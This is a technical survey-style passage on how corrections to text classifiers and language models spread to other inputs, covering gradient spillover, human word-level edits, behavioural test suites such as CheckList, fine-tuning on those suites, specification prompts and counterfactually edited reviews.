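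The same study tested whether a straight-line approximation could describe an entire fine-tuning run. The researchers trained RoBERTa on 14 tasks, each phrased as filling in a missing word, with 16 or 64 examples per class. They counted the approximation as successful if it reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the inner products changed little during training. It succeeded on SST-2 in all five samples of training data when they used plain gradient descent, but failed in all five on sorting questions by type. With 64 examples per class, a classifier built only from the initial gradients scored 89.2% on SST-2, and fine-tuning scored 89.7%. On question types, the scores were 77.8% and 93.2%. The approximation was also worse for standard classifiers, which add a new final layer.

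Keeping the weights close to their starting values helps keep the straight-line approximation of a fine-tuned model accurate. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the starting weights θ₀. They prove an upper bound on how far the fine-tuned model can differ from this approximation. Their bound on how far the weights move grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. A very strong penalty keeps the approximation accurate but can prevent the model from learning the task.

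Corrections that follow one another are harder to predict than single ones. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, studied nine language models with 82 million to 7 billion parameters on five tasks, including SST-2. The straight-line formula typically predicted the effect of a single small update on the loss, up to the largest size they tested. But for more than a third of the combinations of a model and two tasks, the order of two updates already mattered at sizes within that range. The main part of the difference between doing A first and doing B first is

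η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where g_A is the loss gradient for task A and H_B describes how task B's gradient changes as the weights move. In other words, training on A changes what a later step on B will do. The directions that mattered for a task also rotated within 16 to 80 training steps, so gradients computed before a long series of fixes soon go out of date.

### What an explanation of the corrected text leaves out

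Attributions measure how a text's score changes when its words change and the weights stay fixed, whereas spillover depends on how the scores of x and x′ respond to changes in the weights. For "not bad", omission gives attributions of −1.4 for "not" and −1.2 for "bad". A developer might guess that the scores of other reviews containing these words will change, but can't tell from the attributions how close those scores are to zero.

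Attributions can even draw attention away from the words through which a fix affects other reviews. "Plot" has an attribution of 0 in every review. But training the classifier on a review containing "plot" would change that word's weight as much as any other word's in the review, and would shift the score of every review containing it.

Even knowing the classifier's prediction for every possible text would not tell a developer how a fix will change its predictions. A second classifier could have the same word weights plus a weight for the pair "not bad" that is currently 0. It would give every text the same score as the first, so any explanation computed from those scores would also be the same. If a developer trains both in small steps until "not bad" turns positive, the first classifier gets two of the other reviews wrong and the second only one, because a third of the change goes into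 the pair weight. To find out what a fix will do, a developer needs the weights, or has to make the fix on a copy of the classifier and run it on other texts.

### How far one update spreads

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured spillover by comparing loss gradients. Two examples have positive stiffness if a small step that reduces the loss on one also reduces it on the other, and negative stiffness if it raises the loss on the other. They report the average of either the sign or the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

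sign stiffness = E[ sign(g₁ · g₂) ]

cosine stiffness = E[ g₁ · g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖) ]

Stiffness depends on the labels because it is computed from gradients of the loss. "Not bad" and "bad plot" share a word but belong to opposite classes, so their stiffness is negative. An update that raises the score of "not bad" also raises the score of "bad plot", which is right for the first review and wrong for the second.

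They found this pattern when they fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Early in training, stiffness was positive between examples of the same class and negative between examples of different classes. Both values moved towards zero as training continued. Late in training, then, a step on one example didn't consistently help or hurt the others. The effects on individual texts could still be large, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

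Ideally, correcting a network on one text would change its predictions only on similar texts. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (2019) calls a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions more for nearby inputs than for distant ones. In the paper's illustration, a non-linear classifier has this property but a linear one does not. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that this stronger effect on related inputs appears very early in training, well before accuracy levels off. In Ren's example with handwritten digits, a training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to classify a 9 as a 4 but hardly affected its prediction for a 0.

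However, inputs that a network treats as similar may not be similar in meaning. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned models on single samples and measured how other outputs changed. Neither the simple convolutional networks nor the large language model they tested showed the desired decrease in influence with semantic distance.

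Jin and Ren took questions that a language model had answered wrongly and corrected the model on one question at a time, starting from the original model each time. They then tested each corrected model on 3,600 examples from tasks the original had already learned. Depending on the setup, between 1% and 10% of these examples went from right to wrong. The share of correct answers fell by 8.0% for BART0, a model with 400 million parameters, but by less than 0.15% for two larger FLAN-T5 models. If at least 1% of examples went from right to wrong in the FLAN-T5 models too, a nearly equal number must have gone from wrong to right.

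Correcting a series of errors in the same model did much more damage to FLAN-T5 than correcting one. Correct answers on the earlier tasks fell by 3.3% to 5.5% for FLAN-T5 and by 9.3% for BART0. Later corrections also undid some earlier ones. The model gave the right answer more than 95% of the time immediately after each fix, but by the end of the series it still answered only 67% to 90% of the corrected questions correctly.

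Spillover in newer language models can also mean that a model uses content from one training text where it doesn't belong. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) applied the gradient formula to models that generate answers. Ren reports that as a model trained on pairs of questions and answers, it became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the answer to another. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) describes a similar effect with 1,320 unusual texts. After learning one, a model would wrongly use its content in unrelated contexts, and the probability the model had given to the text's key words before training predicted how strong this effect would be.

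Wide effects are not always harmful. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training a reasoning model on a single arithmetic query changed when it declined to answer unanswerable questions in other domains, without harming its deductive reasoning or its refusals of unsafe requests. The query's gradient pointed in a similar direction to the gradients of other unanswerable questions, but its inner products with the gradients for deduction and safety were close to zero. A near-zero inner product is also why the fix for "not bad" did not affect "good plot."

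### Predicting which texts will change

Computing and comparing full gradients for every text takes a lot of processing, so Jin and Ren tried less demanding ways to predict which examples a fix would break. One method used the inner products of final-layer features, which give the correct first-order formula when only the last layer changes. Another did not use the corrected text at all and listed the examples that earlier fixes had broken most often. A third trained a separate model to recognise which pairs of examples interfere. The table gives the F1 of each method, in per cent, with the 780-million-parameter version of FLAN-T5.

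| Prediction based on | BART0, last layer trained | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5, last layer trained | FLAN-T5, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer features | 69.6 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 12.7 |
| Examples broken most often before | 63.0 | 55.8 | 60.0 | 48.4 |
| Separately trained model | 79.3 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 51.5 |

Final-layer features worked reasonably well when the fix changed only the last layer, but when it changed all the weights, they did worse than a list that ignored which text had been corrected. This comparison does not test the full inner product, which would include the other layers.

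In a second study, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren (2024) tested gradients from all layers, but after much more training. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model separately on each of 85 tasks and measured how much worse it became at predicting documents from its original training data. The inner product of gradients had a correlation of only 0.06 with this decline. Text similarity predicted it no better, with correlations of −0.05 for shared vocabulary and 0.02 for the model's internal representations. The one-step formula doesn't cover a full training run, so these results don't contradict it, but they do mean that a developer can't use it to choose which texts to check after such a run.

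Still, the damage was greater on some documents than on others, largely regardless of what the model had learned. Multiplying one number for each task by one number for each document accounted for more than half of the variation. Jin and Ren used such patterns to predict the effects of new tasks. After fine-tuning on a new task, they measured the damage on just 30 examples and estimated the rest from the damage earlier tasks had caused. In one setup, this identified the examples that the model now got wrong with an F1 of 58%, compared with 6% for random guessing.

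## Adding and deleting words by hand

Some classifiers work from a list of words and short phrases. People can correct such a classifier by deleting a word from the list and retraining it, which stops it from using that word in any text. Wu and colleagues tested whether many such edits, each made for a sensible reason, produce a better classifier. They first studied how people decide which words to keep, then had practitioners edit real sentiment classifiers, and finally simulated the process on a much larger scale.

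### Prior belief and score feedback

One hundred crowdworkers each judged whether 56 words were relevant for predicting the sentiment of film reviews. With each word, they saw ten review fragments containing it and two scores, presented as estimates of how well a model would do with and without the word. The researchers invented the scores without using a model, choosing them to conflict with a word's meaning about as often as they agreed with it. For "awful", the scores were 97 with the word and 51 without it, while for "amazing" they were 52 and 94.

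The decisions fit this formula:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 ΔS + 3.464 |P| − 0.621 ΔS |P|

ΔS is the score with the word minus the score without it. |P| is the strength of the word's sentiment, positive or negative, according to a sentiment dictionary. The researchers normalised both. If 1 is the top of each scale, a neutral word has a 21% chance of being judged relevant when the scores are equal and a 44% chance when they support its relevance as strongly as possible. A word with the strongest sentiment has a 90% chance when the scores are equal and an 85% chance when they contradict its relevance as strongly as possible. People therefore relied mainly on what they already believed about the word. They took longer over words whose scores contradicted their meaning, so they did notice the conflicts.

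The dictionary is a rough measure of belief. For example, it rates "Oscar" as neutral, although the word is often used as praise in film reviews.

### Practitioners editing real classifiers

In the next experiment, 25 students and researchers with some training in machine learning edited real models. The models were random forests, an older design that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each person's model had its own random sample of 400 IMDB reviews for training and 100 for development, and the researchers kept 2,500 other reviews for testing. Each model started with about 6,460 words and phrases, and the person judged the 56 most informative about the class. For each word or phrase, the program trained one model with it and one without it, then showed both F1 scores on the development set. If the person chose "irrelevant", the program removed it before showing the next one.

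| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 on the development set | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| Average F1 on the test set | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The practitioners saw their models improve by four points, but on a test set of new reviews the models did no better than before and possibly slightly worse. The change was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.230). Wu and colleagues report that the 95% interval for the average change includes zero, but this doesn't fit their other figures. A mean of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people implies an interval from about −0.019 to −0.003. One of the printed numbers may be wrong, so the safest conclusion is that editing produced no reliable gain. The significance test does not support their summary that practitioners degraded the models.

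Some people ended up with a better model, but the researchers found nothing that set them apart from the others. Even their models' scores rose and fell along the way.

The practitioners weighed their beliefs and the development scores almost exactly as the crowdworkers had. They deleted 28.3 words on average, and would have deleted 25.8 if they had followed the scores. The two sets had about 14 words in common, compared with the roughly 13 expected if people had ignored the scores.

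### How reusing a development set causes overfitting

A development set of 100 reviews gives an imprecise score. A model that classifies 77% of all reviews correctly will usually score between 69% and 85% on a random sample of 100, compared with 75% to 79% on a sample of 2,500. Comparing two models on the same 100 reviews is less noisy, but removing or keeping a word typically changed the practitioners' F1 by 0.04 or 0.05, a difference of a handful of reviews.

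Choosing edits by such differences favors edits that helped by chance. Suppose ten possible edits each change the prediction for two of the 100 development reviews, and each change is as likely to correct an error as to cause one. Each edit then has a 25% chance of correcting two errors and a 25% chance of causing two; otherwise, accuracy stays the same. Keeping only the edits that help adds, on average, half a correct prediction per edit tried, so accuracy on the development set rises by an average of five points after all ten. On new reviews, the kept edits are still as likely to do harm as good.

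Some edits have real effects, but each accepted edit also fits the model a little more closely to those 100 reviews. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) point out in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* that a validation set people use to adjust a model is effectively another training set. Wu and colleagues note that some interactive tools have no development set at all, so people tune their models to the test data and get no sign that anything is wrong. They suggest a reusable holdout set, a technique based on privacy research that makes repeated tests on the same data safer.

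### 97,200 simulated runs

A person can judge only so many words before getting tired, so Wu and colleagues wrote programs that kept editing until they had rejected 1,000 changes in a row. Each program accepted edits based on the word's sentiment, the development score, or both, using weights fitted to the practitioners' decisions.

They also used three editing strategies. The first deleted words and phrases, and the second replaced a word with longer phrases that contain it, such as replacing "destroy" with "destroy the movie" and "destroy terrorism", which indicate different labels. The third imitated a developer who repairs one error at a time. It started with the most badly misclassified document, changed the features responsible until the label was right, and then kept or discarded those changes as a group.

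The simulations used film reviews from IMDB, tweets from Sentiment140, and emails from the company Enron for spam detection. Each run used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 labelled texts, four fifths of them for training, and one of three types of classifier at one of four levels of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Repeating each combination 100 times gave 97,200 runs.

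| Condition | Average change in test F1 | p |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: sentiment | no clear change | 0.118 |
| Rule: development score | no clear change | 0.345 |
| Rule: both | no clear change | 0.144 |
| Strategy: delete words | no clear change | 0.452 |
| Strategy: replace words with phrases | no clear change | 0.241 |
| Strategy: repair one document at a time | no clear change | 0.757 |
| IMDB | up | 0.044 |
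| Sentiment140 | down | 0.004 |
| Enron | down | 0.002 |
| 500 labelled texts | up | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 labelled texts | no clear change | 0.359 |
| 5,000 labelled texts | down | below 0.001 |
| Logistic regression | down | below 0.01 |
| Support vector machine | no clear change | 0.165 |
| Random forest | no clear change | 0.784 |

The effect of the edits varies most clearly with the number of labelled texts. A model trained on 400 reviews has little evidence about most words, so an outside opinion can help it. With 4,000, the model can already learn which words are informative from the training data, and edits are more likely to remove something useful. The changes were small at every training-set size. Their standard deviation was about 0.019 with 500 texts and 0.009 with 5,000, and with so many runs even a tiny average shift can be statistically significant. The IMDB result is the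 weakest of the significant ones, and one like it could easily occur by chance in fifteen tests.

Wu and colleagues had expected repairing one document at a time to do the most damage, but it did no worse than the other strategies. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who work this way, but the simulated developer checked each batch of changes before keeping it, so the result doesn't cover developers who repair errors without checking.

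Overfitting to the development set can't be the only reason for the lack of improvement, because the sentiment rule doesn't use the development score and brought no gain either. Another likely reason is that deleting a word gives the model very little information. Training already gives uninformative words little influence, and nothing changes when a person correctly marks "superb" as relevant.

Very strong regularisation made the edits look more useful, but only because the models were poor to begin with, and they were still poor after editing. Similarly, in a pilot with five labelled texts, edits helped on average, but the models did little better than guessing.

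The practitioners had worked with 500 IMDB reviews. In the simulations, both of those conditions leaned towards improvement, but the practitioners' own average leaned the other way, so the direction of the effect is unsettled even in this narrow setting. The evidence supports the weaker claim that sensible edits to single words don't reliably improve this kind of sentiment classifier.

The claim is also limited to older classifiers, since Wu and colleagues did not test a neural network. People in their experiments saw only the scores and fragments of reviews, without explanations of predictions, and the program carried out every deletion as a command. Wu and colleagues mention a study by Kulesza and colleagues in which a system did explain its predictions, and the system's F1 generally rose as people gave more feedback.

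### Where feedback on words has helped

Deleting words improved a classifier in the 20Newsgroups experiment, which started with ten crowdworkers. Ribeiro and colleagues gave each of the ten retrained classifiers to five other people to edit, then gave each resulting version to five more, producing 250 classifiers by the end of the third round. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work. Participants largely agreed on which words to delete. They removed 200 words on average, 174 of which were picked by at least half of the participants.

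Ribeiro and colleagues measured the improvement on the 1,638 separately collected web pages, where clues such as "Posting" are useless. This choice matters because their own cleaning of the training posts had raised accuracy on those pages but lowered it on held-out posts, so a test on held-out posts would probably have made the crowdworkers' deletions look harmful too. Wu and colleagues tested their film-review models on reviews from the same collection as the training data, so their test would not have shown the benefit of removing an accidental clue found throughout IMDB.

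Feedback on words can also help without such a change in the source of the texts, provided labels are very scarce. In *InterActive Feature Selection*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones asked eight people which words would help to identify a topic. Judging a word took 2.8 seconds on average and labelling a document took 14.3. People recognised 65% of the 20 most informative words, whereas a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents identified 38%.

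The researchers then replayed these judgements to a support vector machine as it learned. They multiplied the value of each word that people had chosen by ten. They left the other words unchanged rather than deleting them, because they expected people to make mistakes. The table gives the F1 scores after training on 7 and 22 labelled documents.

| Topic | 7 documents, labels only | 7, with word feedback | 22 documents, labels only | 22, with word feedback |
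|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Cars or motorcycles | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Company earnings | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Hurricane Mitch | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Middle East politics | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

For cars and motorcycles, the benefit had almost disappeared by 22 documents, presumably because the classifier had by then learned the importance of "car" and "bike". A separate test on 20Newsgroups, with word lists drawn from all the labels, also suggests that a short list that helps at first can soon become a handicap. The best list averaged 48 words with 7 labelled posts and 487 with 22. Wu and colleagues object that Raghavan's experiments had no separate development and test sets, which makes it hard to say how well the gains would generalize. The tasks were also easier to help with than sentiment classification,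 since the name of a hurricane is almost enough to identify the topic of a news story.

### Separating people's knowledge from the model's

Daee and colleagues studied a task closer to sentiment classification, predicting the star ratings of kitchen products from the text of their reviews. Their linear model used 824 words and phrases but had only 500 training reviews. They recruited 48 people and analysed the answers of 45, who used sliders to give the probability that each of 70 words was relevant. The sliders started at zero for 23 people and at the model's estimates for the other 22.

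Showing people the model's estimates creates a problem similar to reusing a development set. If someone sees that the model gives "best" a probability of 0.89 and answers 0.90, most of that answer may come from the training data. A program that treats the answer as new evidence would then count the same data twice.

The correction assumes that people combine the model's estimate with their own knowledge by Bayes' rule, and works backwards to find what they added:

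strength of the person's own evidence = odds the person gives / odds the model gave

For "best", the ratio is (0.90/0.10) / (0.89/0.11) = 1.1, so the answers add hardly any new evidence. For "recommend", the model's estimate was 0.16 and the average answer was 0.74, which gives a ratio of about 15. Here people supplied information that the model had not learned from 500 reviews.

The model's mean squared error on 4,649 other reviews was 1.835 without feedback. It fell to 1.749 with answers from people who had not seen the model's estimates and to 1.744 with answers from people who had. Correcting the answers from people who had seen the estimates reduced the error to 1.705 and improved the predictions for all 22 of them. The correction also reduced the correlation between their answers and the model's estimates from 0.46 to −0.017.

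These test reviews came from the same source as the training reviews, so feedback can help without a change of source. Unlike the practitioners in Wu's experiment, people here could mark words as important and express doubt, and they answered only once, without a score to improve. The amount of training data was similar. However, the studies also differ in other ways, including the model and the measure of success, so they can't show which difference produced the gain. Only the effect of the number of labels is supported by a direct comparison, in Wu's simulations.

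### Neural classifiers and prompts

There appears to be no published repeat of the practitioner experiment with a neural classifier. Such a classifier has no list entry to delete, because a word's influence is spread over weights that it shares with other words. Researchers have instead marked the important words in the training texts and penalised the network when its attributions differ from those marks:

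total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The number λ sets how much weight the marks get. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained an encoder this way on SST-2 and tested it on longer reviews from other sources. They also trained versions that had to keep the explanation loss near its minimum, which forces the attributions to match the marks. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent, averaged over 15 runs.

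| Training | SST-2 | Movies | Yelp | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marked words | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Mild penalty on last-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Forced match, attention across all layers | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
| Forced match, gradient times input | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The mild penalty helped a little on reviews from other sources, mainly because fewer runs turned out badly. But the classifier doesn't seem to have improved by relying more on the marked words. After training, attention in the last layer matched the marks much better, but most other attribution methods gave nearly the same results as before. The two versions that came to rely on the marked words did worse on every dataset. Words that people consider irrelevant evidently carry information the classifier needs, which would also help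 explain why deleting them by hand helps so little.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) applied a similar penalty to four small language models on 14 tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and argument detection. Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about as many as expected by chance, and the gain was consistent across training runs in only 10 of those. Each combination had only three runs, so these counts are uncertain. The clearest benefit was again on unfamiliar material. Marked words raised BERT's F1 in argument detection by 14% on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

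A closer modern counterpart to deleting words is removing concepts from image classifiers that first score a picture on named concepts and then choose a class from those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a language model labelled certain concepts as spurious. On two of four datasets, removing those concepts occasionally worked well but often left the classifier worse than the original. A method that added retraining based on the same labels beat the original on all four.

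With prompted language models, people edit instructions instead of word lists. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had 20 people write and revise prompts for grading the sentiment of tweets on a five-point scale. The participants could read the model's labels but had no correct labels to compare them with. At the end they labelled tweets themselves, and the researchers scored the prompts against these labels. After at least four rounds of revision, only 9 of the 20 had improved their prompts' accuracy. Reviewing more tweets per round sometimes helped. An automatic prompt optimiser was also unreliable with the few labels that people had checked. Unlike Wu's practitioners, whose score became misleading as they reused it, these participants had no score to guide their revisions. He and colleagues recommend starting with at least a small set of hand-labelled texts.

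People's impressions are a poor substitute for such a set. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 180 people, on a classifier that sorted emails about baseball and hockey. Participants who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement, but people generally expected the classifier to get better even when they had given it no feedback.

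## Training on the cases that fail

A neural classifier has no word list to edit, so developers usually correct it by training it on more texts. If it misread "never dull", for example, they might add favourable reviews containing that phrase. This may correct only reviews with that phrase, or it may also improve how the classifier treats "never" before other words. It may also make predictions on ordinary reviews worse. To tell these outcomes apart, developers need to test the classifier on the targeted behaviour, on related behaviour and on ordinary texts.

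### Behavioural test suites

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts a software testing method to language models. A tester lists abilities the task requires, such as handling negation or ignoring people's names, and writes up to three types of test for each.

A minimum functionality test is a short text with a known label, such as "The food is not poor", which a sentiment classifier should label positive or neutral. Testers produce such texts in bulk from templates, for example by combining "I didn't" or "I can't say I" with a list of positive verbs and a list of things. An invariance test changes something irrelevant and requires the prediction to stay the same, as when "Sharon" becomes "Erin" in a complaint about airport staff. A directional expectation test makes a change whose effect has a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame"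 to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the sentiment score more positive. Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled texts because they compare two predictions.

The table shows sentiment classifiers' failure rates on some of these tests, in per cent. The commercial services were Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's in late 2019.

| Test | Commercial services | BERT | RoBERTa |
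|---|---|---|---|
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor") | 19 to 54 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't") | 90 to 100 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with neutral words in between | 98 to 100 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| Changing a person's name | 2 to 15 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Adding a negative phrase | 1 to 35 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Short neutral sentences ("That is a private aircraft") | 0 to 8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |

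BERT and RoBERTa had these failures despite accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2. The last row is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because SST-2 has no neutral class. The researchers counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of the positive class was between one third and two thirds, but nothing in training had encouraged such values. Failure rates on templates also don't estimate how often a classifier fails on real reviews, since a template produces hundreds of nearly identical sentences.

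The suites help people find faults. The team behind one commercial sentiment model found new bugs with CheckList even though it had already tested the model extensively. In a separate study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies this style of testing to prompted language models.

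### Fine-tuning on the suite

A developer who finds that a classifier fails a test may want to train the classifier on that test. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) measured the effects of doing so in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, using BERT, SST-2 and the CheckList suite for sentiment. The suite contains about 68,000 minimum functionality tests, 9,000 directional tests and 8,000 invariance tests. Many of its texts are about airlines, whereas SST-2 comes from film reviews.

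Minimum functionality tests have labels, so the usual loss function applies to them. For an invariance test, let ŷ₀ be the predicted probabilities for the original text and ŷ₁ those for the altered one. The loss is

−Σₖ ŷ₀[k] log ŷ₁[k]

where k runs over the classes. For a directional test the loss is −log(1 − ε), where ε is how far the prediction moved in the forbidden direction.

Luz de Araujo and Roth compared four ways of training:

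- on SST-2 only
- on SST-2, then on the suite
- on SST-2 and the suite mixed together
- on SST-2, then on the mixture

The researchers then varied how closely the scoring tests resembled the training tests. A functionality is one specific behaviour, such as "a negated positive statement is negative", and a functionality class is a group of these, such as negation or fairness. In the easiest condition, they trained the classifier on every functionality and scored it on new texts from the same functionalities. Next, they trained it on all functionalities but one, scored it on the one left out, and repeated this for each functionality. They did the same with whole classes, and finally with whole types of test, for example training on invariance and directional tests and scoring on minimum functionality tests.

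The published score is the harmonic mean of the suite's average pass rate s and the accuracy a on SST-2, 2sa / (s + a). Solving this for s gives the pass rates below, in per cent, for ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | SST-2 accuracy | Functionalities seen in training | Unseen functionality | Unseen class | Unseen test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 only | 91.7 | none seen | 60.5 | 60.5 | 60.5 |
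| SST-2, then suite | 82.3 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 79.6 | 55.0 |
| SST-2 and suite mixed | 91.3 | 97.2 | 90.7 | 71.3 | 59.2 |
| SST-2, then mixture | 90.8 | 97.2 | 89.3 | 72.0 | 59.5 |

The second classifier is nearly perfect on the functionalities it trained on, but it fails about a fifth of the tests from an unseen class. It also misclassifies 77 of the 436 SST-2 test sentences, compared with 36 before the fix. A developer who scored it only on the functionalities it trained on would miss both problems.

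The fix did generalise, though, raising pass rates on unseen functionalities and classes well above 60.5%. Some of that rise may have little to do with language, because the suite has many neutral texts and the original classifier had never learned to give middling probabilities. Training on almost any part of the suite could teach it this, which would help on neutral texts in the parts left out.

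A classifier can also generalise wrongly from one functionality to another. In a suite for detecting duplicate questions, "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?" A classifier that trains on only one of these functionalities can learn to give all questions with swapped names the label from that functionality, and so fail the other completely. For such pairs, leaving the whole class out of training gave better results than leaving out one functionality.

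### Passing the tests by ignoring the text

A classifier that labels every text negative with full confidence passes every invariance test, because its prediction never changes. It also passes the directional tests in the sentiment suite, because its prediction never moves the wrong way. Both losses are then zero, so training on them does not correct this behaviour.

Something close to this happened when Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned the SST-2 classifier on invariance and directional tests alone. It labelled 95.2% of the SST-2 test sentences negative, although only 47.3% were, so its accuracy was at most about 52%. On the minimum functionality tests, it labelled all but 0.3% positive. In effect, the classifier labelled film reviews negative and texts that resembled the suite positive, regardless of sentiment.

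Including labelled tests in the training data keeps a model from giving the same answer to every test in the suite, but it doesn't protect performance on other texts. The most extreme case was a larger BERT model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. After fine-tuning on a whole suite, including labelled tests, it answered 3.8% of ordinary questions exactly right, down from 84.6%. Some of the models trained this way solved the labelled tests almost perfectly but answered invariance tests and ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing.

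Mixing the original data back in addresses this because a change that damages predictions on film reviews now raises the training loss. The mixed sentiment classifier got 398 of the 436 SST-2 sentences right, against 400 for the original, and the question-answering model recovered to 85.5%. But mixing protects only what the original data cover. Luz de Araujo and Roth report that it also improved scores on unseen functionalities, but their combined score includes SST-2 accuracy. For ordinary fine-tuning on sentiment, mixing lowered the pass rate slightly on unseen functionalities and by about eight points on unseen classes.

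Other changes to the training procedure shift this balance. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one of them. When the classifier trained on SST-2 first and then on the mixture, tripling the usual dropout rate raised the pass rate on unseen classes from 72% to 81% and left SST-2 accuracy at 90.6%. Updating only the final layer kept SST-2 accuracy at 92.2%, but the classifier then passed only 69% of tests from functionalities it had trained on.

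Of the 24 combinations of training data and technique for each task, 20 improved the combined score on unseen classes for sentiment, 7 for duplicate questions and none for question answering. Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on behavioural tests with the methods available in 2023.

### Writing the specifications into a prompt

A developer can tell a prompted language model how to behave instead of training it on examples. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) wrote one sentence for each functionality, such as a rule that a person's nationality is irrelevant to the sentiment, and put them all in the prompt. To simulate a developer forgetting to specify a behaviour, they removed the sentence that applied to the text being classified, or all the sentences in the same class as that sentence.

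The table gives the same combined score of SST-2 accuracy and suite pass rate, in per cent, for prompts without solved examples. The models are now several generations old.

| Model | No specifications | All specifications | Without the one that applies | Without its class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | 80.2 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 90.8 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 82.1 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
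| Zephyr | 89.2 | 87.1 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 93.1 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 88.8 |

Specifications made the best sentiment classifier worse and improved two that had started with lower scores. On average across sentiment, duplicate questions, question answering and hate speech, they improved models with at least 3 billion parameters and made smaller ones worse. Asking ChatGPT to name the relevant rules and explain its reasoning before answering reduced its sentiment score further, to 78.0.

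The small gap between the last three columns suggests that a prompt overfits to the listed behaviours much less than fine-tuning does. It also means that a rule does not act mainly on the texts it describes. Luz de Araujo and Roth ranked functionalities in all four tasks by how much the full list helped, and the ranking hardly changed when they removed the relevant rule for each functionality (the rank correlation was 0.89). The list helped most with functionalities that involved conventions of the task, such as when to answer "neutral", and did most harm to those that required linguistic skill, such as handling negation.

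Rules could also interfere with one another. Under one rule in the sentiment list, answering "yes" to a question that expresses an opinion counts as agreeing with that opinion. Some models also applied the rule to neutral questions answered with "yes", which they should have labeled neutral.

### Reviews edited to reverse their label

A suite built from templates contains sentences that few people would write. Counterfactually augmented data, another source of corrective examples, starts from real reviews. People edit each review just enough to make the opposite label correct, and the classifier trains on both versions.

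Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton had crowdworkers revise about 2,500 IMDB reviews in this way for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. They swapped adjectives, inserted qualifiers, hinted at sarcasm or changed "3 stars" to "8 stars". Each revision took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

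The table gives accuracy in per cent on 488 original reviews and their 488 revised versions, for a support vector machine that uses word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
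| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

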